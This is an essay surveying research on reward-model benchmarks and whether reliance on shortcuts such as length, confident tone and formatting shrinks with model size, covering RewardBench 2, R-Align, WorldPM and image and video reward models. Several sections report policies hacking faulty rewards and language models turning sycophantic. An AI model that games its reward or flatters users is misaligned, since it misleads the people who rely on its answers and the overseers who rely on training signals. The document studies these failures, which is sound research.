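Chatbot developers seldom train a whole policy just to evaluate a reward model. Instead, they look up its score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts and answers labelled to show which answers are better. Larger reward models tend to score higher, but there are reasons to doubt that this trend shows convergence. Tien and colleagues' robots failed under rewards with over 90% test accuracy. Researchers have found further reasons for doubt in language models by comparing benchmark scores with the behaviour of policies trained on the same reward models.

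### What RewardBench 2 measures, and what it predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. Five of its six subjects are factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of them right, and earns the point if the right one scores highest, so guessing would earn 25%. The sixth subject, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. The final score is the unweighted average over the six subjects.

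A fixed set of test cases like this is an audit distribution, and it may have little in common with the policy-induced distribution.

Scores rise with model size. A reward model with 4 billion parameters that the company Skywork built on a Qwen3 language model scored 75.5, and the version with 8 billion scored 78.4. Malik and colleagues attribute such gains to stronger base models. Both sides of the dispute expect these gains, since a model that is better at mathematics will identify more correct solutions however much weight it puts on length.

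Malik and colleagues checked how well the RewardBench 2 score predicts results in use. They had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models select the answer it scored highest. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Such a strong correlation over a wide range of reward models makes RewardBench 2 a sensible guide for anyone who wants a reward model to choose among finished answers.

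They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with about the same average, close to 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Other reward-model benchmarks had the same weakness.

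Best-of-16 selection can only return an answer that the starting model would have written. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, by the formula Gao and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further and produce answers outside the benchmark. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar gap from an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with increasing amounts of noise. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. The experiment used another reward model as the true reward, so it has the same weakness as Gao and colleagues' stand-in judge.

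### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The way people build a benchmark can introduce shortcuts. To get wrong answers for the staying-on-topic questions, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly, so that answers to the altered prompt would not fit the original. They got some of the factual errors by instructing a model to make subtle mistakes. Answers produced in these ways may share traces of the procedure, such as a turn of phrase, and a reward model that detected the traces would score points without checking the topic or the facts. The best reward model in the published table scored 98.4% on staying on topic, but we cannot tell from the score alone whether it checked the topic or detected such traces.

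In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a reward model reaches the correct verdict for bad reasons. They studied generative reward models, language models that compare two answers in writing and then name the better one. For each pair, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of the correct verdict and later checked whether the reward model's explanation matched it. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but does so because it has bullet points.

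Two of the judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but they differed widely in their reasons:

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Share of correct verdicts with a mismatched reason, Qwen3-14B | The same share, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
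| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B therefore gave the right verdict with a mismatched reason on about 32% of all pairs. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

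Bad reasons are a plausible cause, but Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, and the PPO experiments suggest that this matters. Lai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways. One version was rewarded for correct verdicts alone, and the policy trained on it averaged 59.4. The other was rewarded for correct verdicts with matching reasons, and its policy averaged 61.7. Rewarding verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained on that judge still did slightly better than the policy trained on the original Qwen3-14B, so worse reasons did not always mean a worse policy.

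Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's results, depending on the benchmark. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted only if the reason also matched. Accuracies on HelpSteer3 spanned only about three percentage points, so a strong correlation with accuracy was unlikely, whereas Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent. As with the robots, accuracy is better at separating poor reward models from decent ones than at ranking the decent ones.

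More capable judges mostly gave better reasons, as a defender of convergence would expect. On HelpSteer3, the mismatched share was 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The exception was RRM-32B, which has more parameters than either Qwen3 model but gave worse reasons than both. A judge's written explanation may differ from what produced its verdict, so the mismatched share does not measure reliance.

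### Accurate rewards that teach badly

Accuracy records which of two answers scores higher, but not by how much. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Noam Razin and colleagues (2025) that training also depends on how widely the scores vary among the policy's own answers to a prompt. Luo and colleagues' rule for the robot and the drawer shows why. Under that rule, the true reward at first grows at a rate equal to the covariance between the learned and true scores.

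If four equally common answers have true values 0, 1, 2 and 3, a reward A that scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 ranks them perfectly, while a reward B that scores them 0, 1, 3 and 2 puts the best answer second. Only A gets the point on a best-of-four test. But the covariance with the true value is 0.0125 for A and 1 for B, so training on B at first improves the policy 80 times as fast. Multiplying A's scores by 100 would fix this, but you can't tell from A's accuracy that its scores need rescaling.

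Rare errors are a separate danger. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a proof by Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a small average error in the reward does not in general guarantee low regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. To discourage drastic changes, training usually includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

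Suppose the starting policy gives a bad kind of answer once in 10,000 times. This answer should score −3, but the reward model gives it +3. It correctly gives all other answers 0. The average error is 0.0006 points, which is too small for most tests to detect. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the bad answer's odds by exp(15), about 3.3 million, so it makes up 99.7% of the trained policy's answers.

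### A penalty on length

Engineers who find a shortcut in a reward model often try to correct for it. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested what such a correction does to the policy, in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led Malik and colleagues' table with a score of 84.1. They subtracted a charge for length:

adjusted score = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

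Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot. Training ran for 600 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws a group of answers to each prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value.

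Afterwards they asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
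| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty made answers shorter, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate, and the policy's confidence predicted less well which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The changes at λ = 8 are statistically significant, while most of those at λ = 4 are too small to be sure of. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user objected, did not clearly change.

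Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this effect, in which correcting one shortcut pushes the policy toward another. They suggest that a policy can save words by dropping hedges such as "I may be wrong", and that reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher. They did not test whether this particular reward model does so.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lost accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence for the other 4. A preference for confident wording alone would not easily explain the loss of accuracy. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is rough, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, because the four seeds differed.

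The penalty may also have overcorrected for length. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens reduces the penalty by 2.7 points, which is nearly the lead needed for a 95% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. Lamparth and colleagues chose λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. Without a penalty, answers had grown by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit may have restricted their growth. A penalty of 8 could therefore have turned a mild preference for long answers into a strong preference for short ones. The experiment is good evidence that correcting for one shortcut can have harmful side effects that a general benchmark does not reveal, but it covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

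### Removing a bias on paper

A more careful correction starts by measuring the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines linear reliance by fitting the reward with a weighted sum of listed features:

r ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + …

The weights g minimise the average squared error over the audit distribution. They are given by g = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φr], where φ is the list of features and E is the average over the audit distribution. Defining reliance by these weights is weaker than defining it as the change in score when only one feature changes. If long answers contain more facts and the feature list omits facts, the weight on length will include the value of those facts.

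The standard correction subtracts the estimated contribution of length:

r′ = r − g₁ × length

On the same audit distribution, the linear reliance of r′ on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so r′ is bound to pass a check for leftover length bias on those cases. Passing does not establish how a policy will behave under r′, as an example with two shortcuts shows.

Let L be length and C confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and let r = L + C. The correction removes L and leaves r′ = C. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution in which L and C have correlation ρ, and β = 1, the optimal policy has these averages:

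- average length = weight on L + ρ × weight on C
- average confidence = weight on C + ρ × weight on L

One policy pads its long answers with repetition, so ρ = 0. The correction works for this policy, lowering its average length from 1 to 0 and leaving its average confidence at 1. Another policy's answers are long because they are full of hedges, so ρ = −0.5. The correction lowers its average length from 0.5 to −0.5, but also doubles its average confidence from 0.5 to 1.

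The reward's weight on confidence was 1 throughout. The length bonus had kept confidence down by favouring hedged answers, and the correction removed that effect. A shortcut can therefore become more visible in a policy's behaviour even if the reward model relies on it no more than before.

Real corrections can go wrong in a related way. *Reward Bias Substitution* retests a published method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But a policy chooses among answers to one prompt, and a correlation across prompts may arise only because some questions need longer answers. Within prompts, the correlation became negative for all four of the newer reward models, and for three of them it was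 stronger than before. In the smallest of the four, it went from +0.088 to −0.228. On a set of school mathematics problems, the correction reduced the accuracy of best-of-n selection from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and left it unchanged with another. A method that removes length with a probe did better on this test.

The choice of audit cases also matters, because if a reward contains both L and L², the fitted slope depends on how long the audit answers are. In one calculation by Lamparth and colleagues, the slope was 1.00 for audit answers of average length and −1.40 for audit answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first slope lowered the policy's true reward by 0.10, and subtracting the second raised it by 0.14.

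### One benchmark score, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effects by comparing the optimal policies under r and r′. They check whether the average true reward changes, and whether the average of any shortcut other than the corrected one changes.

| True reward | Other shortcuts stay the same | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
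| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can distinguish between success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection. The result covers accuracy, win rates, linear reliance and reward distances such as EPIC. It holds even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every answer, which no real benchmark does.

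The proof adds one feature to the two-shortcut example. Let Q be the quality that people care about, so that the true reward is Q, and let r = L + C + Q. In the audit distribution, the three features are uncorrelated. The correction gives r′ = C + Q. Now take four starting policies that differ only in how length goes together with confidence and quality in their own answers. With β = 1, removing the weight on length changes average confidence by minus the first correlation and average quality by minus the second:

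| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers, their scores before and after the correction and their true rewards are identical in all four rows. Any number computed from them must be identical too, yet the outcomes differ. (The published proof uses +0.5 where the first column has −0.5, so confidence falls instead of rising. The definition counts either as substitution, which is a rather generous use of the word.)

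The outcome depends on the policy, and the benchmark contains no information about the policy, so adding questions or subjects to the benchmark does not help. Comparisons between model sizes have the same limit. Even if a large reward model has less linear reliance on length than a small one on a fixed set of answers, the policy trained on it may still be worse, or may rely more on another shortcut.

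Benchmarks are still useful despite the theorem, which shows that four such policies can exist but not how often real ones differ so sharply. A correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results is informative. Benchmarks can also test which features a reward model relies on when it scores ordinary answers, if their makers design them for it. RM-Bench, for example, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive length or formatting, so a reward model that relies heavily on style will get them wrong. Such pairs test convergence much better than overall accuracy does, although they cover only the shortcuts their makers thought of and the answers they collected in advance.

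### What would be enough

A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measuring the average true reward and the average of every other shortcut in each policy's answers, is enough to determine the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these quantities.

Some of the assumptions are mild. Scores and features must be bounded, no listed feature may duplicate a combination of the others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption can fail for features such as the number of exclamation marks, which cannot increase much in a very short answer. With a finite number of answers, experimenters also need a margin within which they treat a change as zero.

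Two requirements are much harder to meet. The experimenter needs a complete list of shortcuts and either the true reward or a measure of it that does not share the reward model's mistakes. A shortcut here is a feature that adds nothing to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often does not fit this definition because longer answers can be more complete. The list must be complete because a study that tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution only among those three.

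Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported all the necessary evidence. In 5 of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for 2 of these the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 measured policies and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other shortcuts. The other 13 did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, although length corrections seem likely to affect it. The 12 improvements may well be genuine, and missing evidence does not mean that any of these corrections failed.

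If the audit answers come from the policy that an engineer plans to train, and β is known, the engineer can estimate what the optimal policy would do without training it, by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). But the estimate cannot account for kinds of answer missing from the sample. In the earlier example, where a bad kind of answer went from one in 10,000 to 99.7% of the output, a sample of 1,000 answers would have a 90% chance of containing none of that kind.

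## Reliance on style from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters: the WorldPM curves

One way to look for convergence is to track how much reward models that differ mainly in size rely on a few shortcuts. In May 2025, Wang, Lin and colleagues at Fudan University and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen language models, published results for such a series in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs, and recorded how closely each model's choices followed the length and formatting of the answers.

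The pairs come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users vote answers up or down. For each question, the team drew two answers with different net votes and treated the one with the higher net vote as preferred. They had also tried Reddit and Quora, but with 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained on StackExchange did best on all five benchmark scores they compared. StackExchange's mathematics forum alone gave almost the same results. All three WorldPM reward models start from Qwen2.5 models and were trained on each pair once.

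### Where size helped and where it did not

Wang and colleagues measured progress by test loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the labelled choice. A model that gives that choice a probability of 50%, as in a coin toss, has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

In WorldPM's adversarial tests, the worse answer reads well but contains a factual error, wanders off the topic or leaves something out. The loss on these tests fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same percentage. A defender of convergence would predict this result, because the tests break the usual link between polish and quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports a power law, for validation loss in reward models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, but validation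 loss can fall without any change in reliance on shortcuts.

The six objective tests have checkable answers in subjects such as coding, mathematics and science. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including a set of science questions. The largest model improved on all six.

Subjective tests ask which answer people or GPT-4 preferred. On these tests, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, and the largest model did about as well as the middle one. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of these judges favoured long, heavily formatted answers more than the reward models did. To check, they predicted the judges' labels from a weighted sum of the difference in the reward model's scores for the two answers and the differences in their length and numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. With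 this correction for style, the largest model beat the middle one on crowdsourced labels, but not on GPT-4's.

Even after the correction for style, more training data did not help. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines, the correction changed little, so these four features cannot explain the flat curve there. Disagreement among judges also limits how low the loss can go, but the models had probably not reached that limit on the crowdsourced test. A 7-billion-parameter model agreed with 62.8% of the crowd's choices after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, and with 65.5% after training on the same number of pairs from a general preference dataset. Forum votes seem to reflect slightly different preferences from those of chatbot users. The subjective tests come closest to measuring what people care about, so their flat curves are a real gap in the case for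 convergence.

One test of harmlessness reversed the usual trend. The loss fell with training in the smallest model, levelled off in the middle one and rose in the largest. Wang and colleagues think the largest model had come to treat harmless questions as dangerous when they only sound dangerous.

### The phi coefficient

To measure how closely choices follow style, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two variables that each take only two values. Take pairs of answers A and B, and count how often each combination occurs:

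| | A chosen | B chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A is longer | a | b |
| B is longer | c | d |

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

φ is 1 if the longer answer always wins, 0 if length and choice are unrelated, and −1 if the shorter answer always wins. Wang and colleagues computed it once for the reward model's choices and once for the forum's votes.

WorldPM also reports that, early in training, the reward model picked the right answer in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won the vote, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had won. An invented sample shows how this affects φ. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, A is the longer answer in half of them, and voters preferred the longer answer in 600. The model then picks the longer answer in 82% of those 600 pairs and in 43% of the other 400, a total of 664.

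| | Voters chose A | Voters chose B | Model chose A | Model chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 300 | 200 | 332 | 168 |
| B is longer | 200 | 300 | 168 | 332 |

For the voters, φ = (300² − 200²) / 500² = 0.20. For the model, φ = (332² − 168²) / 500² = 0.33.

During training, accuracy stayed about the same on pairs where the longer answer had won. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer had won rose slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the invented sample, the model's φ would drop to the voters' 0.20 once this second accuracy reached 73%. The model would then make 108 mistakes in favour of longer answers and 108 in favour of shorter ones. A φ above the voters' level therefore means that more of the model's mistakes favour longer answers than shorter ones.

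In the real data, φ tended to fall as models grew and were trained on more pairs, both for length and for Markdown, the markup that produces lists, headings and bold text. But it always stayed above the voters' φ. For both models and voters, the correlation was stronger for length than for Markdown.

The same coefficient can expose shortcuts in a benchmark. One coding test pairs right and wrong answers from the same language model. Wang and colleagues found that correctness and length had a φ of −0.62 for the answers by Claude 3 Haiku, so a reward model could have scored well on those pairs by choosing the shorter program. They removed Haiku's answers from the test.

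### Why phi can fall when reliance does not

The decline in φ fits the convergence claim, but φ can fall while reliance on style stays the same, because φ depends only on which answer scores higher and reliance is how much style changes the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points to the longer of two answers, about the lead that gives a 60% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the difference in their content scores is independent of length and normally distributed around zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5 points, the longer answer wins 79% of comparisons and φ is 0.58. If a larger model adds the same 0.4 points but separates good content from bad more sharply, so that the standard deviation is 2 points, the longer answer wins 58% and φ is 0.16. The larger model is much better at ranking finished answers, yet a policy would still earn 0.4 points for padding.

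A φ above the voters' level is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues call it over-reliance on style, but some of the excess may come from a limited ability to judge content, which improves with larger models and more data, rather than from an exaggerated weight on length. A model that could use only the lengths of two answers would do best to choose the longer one every time. Its φ would then be 1 even if it correctly gave the longer answer a 60% chance of winning.

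The voters' φ isn't the right target either. Wang and colleagues point out that long forum answers often took more effort and may be better for that reason, but voters may also simply be impressed by length. A reward model that reproduced every vote would reproduce both effects. Matching φ also doesn't show that a model judges content. A model that chose the longer answer in a random 20% of pairs and chose at random in the rest would match the voters' 0.20 without using the content at all. Reducing the correlation between reward and length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two ways of reducing it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

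The evidence also comes from only one model family at three sizes, too few to tell whether a curve reaches zero or levels off above it. Length and Markdown are easy to count, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emotional and cultural preferences are hard to capture. They did not measure confident tone or agreement with the user, so the models may have come to rely on these as φ for length fell. Auditors came closer to measuring reliance when they compared Skywork reward models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters by editing one attribute at a time, an intervention that the WorldPM curves do not include.

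### Choosing among 256 answers and spotting planted errors

Some of *WorldPM*'s other results support convergence better than the φ curves do. In one experiment, a chatbot wrote 256 answers to each question and the reward models selected the best. The selected answers became shorter as the reward models trained on more data, and the largest model selected shorter answers than the middle one. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, the selected answers kept improving until the reward models had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is not, scores rose and fell with length, and the largest model's selections were best after only 0.6 million pairs.

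The team also trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three smaller preference datasets, then tested them on pairs in which one answer contains a planted factual error. The table gives the accuracy of the models that had not been trained on the forum data, before and after the style correction used in the subjective tests.

| Preference data | 7B | 7B, corrected for style | 72B | 72B, corrected for style |
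|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 51.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 57.4% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 57.0% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

The smaller models did little better than chance, although their scores contained enough information about the errors to get about 80% right once the correction removed the effect of style. On average, the correction added 25 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones. The team fitted the correction on the test pairs themselves, so it can also gain accuracy from any link between style and correctness in the test, and the remaining 7 points may not reflect reliance on style. But both sizes were tested on the same pairs and had similar corrected accuracies, so most of the drop from 25 to 7 points is probably due to less reliance on style.

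Model size mattered more here than the number of pairs. Going from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs barely changed the correction for the smaller models, though the datasets also differ in content. Training first on the 15 million forum pairs raised the smaller models' uncorrected accuracy to between 65% and 67%, but gave the larger models no advantage on this test.

### Reward models for pictures

Reward models that judge answers about pictures can learn a shortcut that counting words or headings would not reveal. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on three datasets and tested each model on all three. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-capable model, labelled the pairs of answers in VLFeedback. In POVID, the worse answers are good answers with false details added. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes.

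| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset a model had trained on and 68.1% on the others. When Li and colleagues removed the pictures from both training and testing, accuracy on the dataset used for training fell by 1.2 points. Models could usually identify the better answer from the text alone. In POVID, for example, the false details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to penalize irrelevant description without checking it against the picture. Text-only accuracy remained high on test sets in which the longer answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, so a reward model could lose all correlation with length and still rely on other patterns in the wording.

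Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version had the highest overall accuracy, but all three did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. This is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because a text-only model got 99.5% of the POVID test pairs right. Hardly any labels contradict the shortcut, so the situation is almost the same as in the example of the cup that always curves around the laptop. Pretraining might have made up for the lack of contradicting labels, but it did not at 8 billion parameters.

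The amount of data made little difference. Average accuracy on the other two datasets was 78.8% with 3,000 instructions from VLFeedback, 78.4% with 5,000 and 79.3% with 79,000.

A change in how the training weighted the pairs helped much more. Li and colleagues trained a second, text-only model alongside the first and multiplied each pair's contribution by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the picture)

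If the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 on a pair and the full model has a loss of 0.3, the pair's weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, the weight is 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that can't be judged well from the text alone. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. The pairs and the pretrained models were unchanged, so ordinary training had left useful information in the pictures unused. The largest model gained most, which suggests that greater size had given it abilities that its reward score did not fully reflect.

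### Reward models for video

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of reward model on videos from familiar and unfamiliar generators. The two tasks were recognising impossible physics and deformed bodies, and judging whether a video matched its prompt.

| Parameters | Physics and bodies, familiar | Physics and bodies, unfamiliar | Match to prompt, familiar | Match to prompt, unfamiliar |
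|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| 8 billion | 78.5% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 63.5% |
| 14 billion | 78.6% | 81.7% | 78.8% | 65.3% |

Increasing model size helped more on unfamiliar videos than on familiar ones, as one would expect if larger models relied less on quirks of the training data, but the study's measures do not identify which features any of the models used. Most of the gain came before 8 billion parameters. From 8 to 14 billion, the average gap in score between good and bad unfamiliar videos shrank from 5.51 to 5.19 points on the first task and from 0.92 to 0.71 on the second. Lian and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed more or more varied data.

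*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support for scale. It tested reward models for images and video with 1 to 26 billion parameters, and the larger ones led to better images and videos. Their rewards also stayed more varied late in training. Wu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to reward hacking, because a policy that has found a trick tends to produce similar outputs with uniformly high scores. The variance is weaker evidence than the improvement in quality, since a noisy reward also produces varied scores and a policy can apply one trick to many different pictures. At 2 billion parameters, a model that used its probability of answering "yes" as the score kept more variance than one with a numerical output. But when Lian and colleagues tried a "yes" score in their own system, it was less accurate than their design on both tasks.

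### Judges that reason before they choose

Language models that write out comparisons of answers have also improved with size. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5 models on explanations written by stronger models, then rewarded them for correct verdicts. The trained models' average score on three reward-model benchmarks was 73.9 at 7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion, and the training improved larger models more. On the style-sensitive RM-Bench, the scores were 70.2, 76.1 and 79.1.

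Older reward models that output only a number showed no such trend. The InternLM2 reward model averaged 73.9 with 7 billion parameters and 73.6 with 20 billion, while a Skywork model averaged 77.5 with 8 billion and another averaged 73.8 with 27 billion. The Skywork models came from different base families, Llama and Gemma, so size may not explain the difference. InternLM2 is a fairer comparison, and its larger model scored better on two benchmarks and worse on the third.

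An example from *RM-R1* suggests that training can change a judge's reasons at a fixed size. Asked to compare answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on correct verdicts preferred one for its long, well-organised list. The version first trained on written explanations gave accuracy the most weight and identified some of the listed symptoms as not typical of the disease. The results on model size, like other benchmark scores, do not separate better knowledge from lower reliance on style.

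### Sycophancy in larger policies

The best-known shortcut that grows with scale occurs in policies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites the finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Researchers call this inverse scaling because the larger model does worse.

Inverse scaling in a policy does not establish inverse scaling in a reward model. A language model learns to continue text, and in that text people who state an opinion may often get agreement in reply. A larger model could predict that agreement better even if no reward model had favoured it.

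Later studies have traced when in training sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models from five lineages at each available stage of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes most sycophancy to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and little to preference training.

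These findings make Perez and colleagues' trend weaker evidence about reward models, since much of the behaviour can arise without one. They also complicate the case for convergence. If a base model learns in pretraining both what is true and a habit of agreeing, a reward model built on it might rely on either. The labels may not correct this, because people favour agreement too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

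Larger models do not always show more sycophancy either. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), small vision-language models scored pictures of fantasy characters, and the rate of sycophantic scoring fell as model size increased (correlation −0.96). The reported significance level implies that only about six models were tested. Sycophancy here meant giving generous scores that the picture did not support, which is different from repeating a user's opinion. None of these studies measured how a reward model's reliance on agreement changes with its size.

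### A larger policy can hack less under the same reward

Developers often enlarge the policy and the reward model together, so a decline in reward hacking may come from either change. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward fixed and varied only the policy. The policies had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The reward was a simple rule that scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model from the same Qwen family judged whether the policies had exploited the rule.

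The judge classified 42.6% of outputs as reward hacking with a policy of 2 billion parameters, 19.1% with 8 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion. The reward was equally faulty for the largest and smallest policies. Even at 32 billion parameters, the judge rated 54.9% of the answers worse than those the policy had given before reinforcement learning. Changing the rule so that it compared answers with a reference reduced hacking at every size, to 25.5% for the smallest policy and 11.9% for the largest.

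A developer who had trained a new reward model for each of these policies could have mistaken the same decline for convergence in the reward. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, stronger policies did not find more loopholes, contrary to the usual fear. Both experiments used fairly small policies by current standards.

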